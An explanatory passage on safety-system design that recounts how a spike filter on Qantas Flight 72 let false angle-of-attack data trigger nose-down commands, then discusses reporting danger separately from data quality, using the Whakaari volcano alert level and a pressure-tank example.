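In Tempe, a precaution against false alarms held back a correct response. The opposite failure happened on Qantas Flight 72, where the computers responded wrongly despite a precaution against false sensor readings. Engineers had written the rules that filtered the readings, and the computers had not learned anything from data, so the problem does not depend on machine learning.

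On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three units that measured its motion and the surrounding air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, and pushing the nose down is the right response. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down, although the real angle did not require it.

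The command lasted less than two seconds, but investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said it was enough to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, less severe drop followed nearly three minutes later.

The computers normally filtered out such spikes, but the filter could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, the investigators explain in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*.

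A simplified filter shows how this can happen. When a reading jumps, the filter ignores the sensor for 1.2 seconds and keeps using the last good value, then accepts whatever the sensor reports. A single short spike does no harm because the reading is back to normal by then. But if a second spike arrives exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, the filter accepts it as the new value. The filter treats the two short faults as one lasting change because it does not examine the readings in between.

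The aircraft had three units to protect it against a fault in one of them, but this worked only if the computers always rejected the faulty unit's data in favour of data from the other two. The ATSB (2011) found that the computers did not do so in this very specific situation. Airbus redesigned the filter so that incorrect data from any single unit could no longer affect the result.

Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the flaw. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. At that rate, a million hours of test flights would have had less than a 4% chance of producing it. Engineers could have found it sooner by feeding the filter artificial spikes at many intervals, but they would have had to think of trying 1.2 seconds. The investigators never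 established why the unit sent false data, so Airbus had to make the filter safe without knowing the cause.

### Danger and data quality

A system can report how serious a danger seems separately from how good its data are. If it combined the two into one number, an operator couldn't tell a poorly measured serious danger from a well-measured moderate one. For example, multiplying a danger of 0.8 by a data quality of 0.5 gives 0.4, the same result as for a danger of 0.4 with perfect data. The operator needs another measurement quickly in the first case, but another would add little in the second.

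In 2026, someone who saw only the official alert level at Whakaari could not tell whether the volcano had become more active or its monitoring had become worse. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari as Alert Level Remains* (2026) reports that gas emissions had been declining since December 2024 and that observers had seen no eruptive activity since March. The level nevertheless stayed at 2 because there was no monitoring equipment on the island. This caution is sensible, since a lack of alarming data means little when the instruments are missing.

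For the pressure tank, the two ratings could lead to different responses:

| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **Low apparent danger** | continue | inspect the gauges and don't relax other precautions |
| **High apparent danger** | shut down | lower the pressure at once and take an independent reading |

When the danger is high and the data are poor, the system should take a precaution that causes little disruption and that the operator can reverse if the reading turns out to be false. If no such precaution exists, the cost-loss rule still applies, and a shutdown may be right despite the poor data.

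Poor data can also be a sign of danger. A fire may burn through a detector's cable, and an overheated tank may destroy its own gauge. A system that ignores a failed sensor could therefore become less cautious during an emergency. To avoid this, designers need to know how often sensors fail during emergencies compared with ordinary days.
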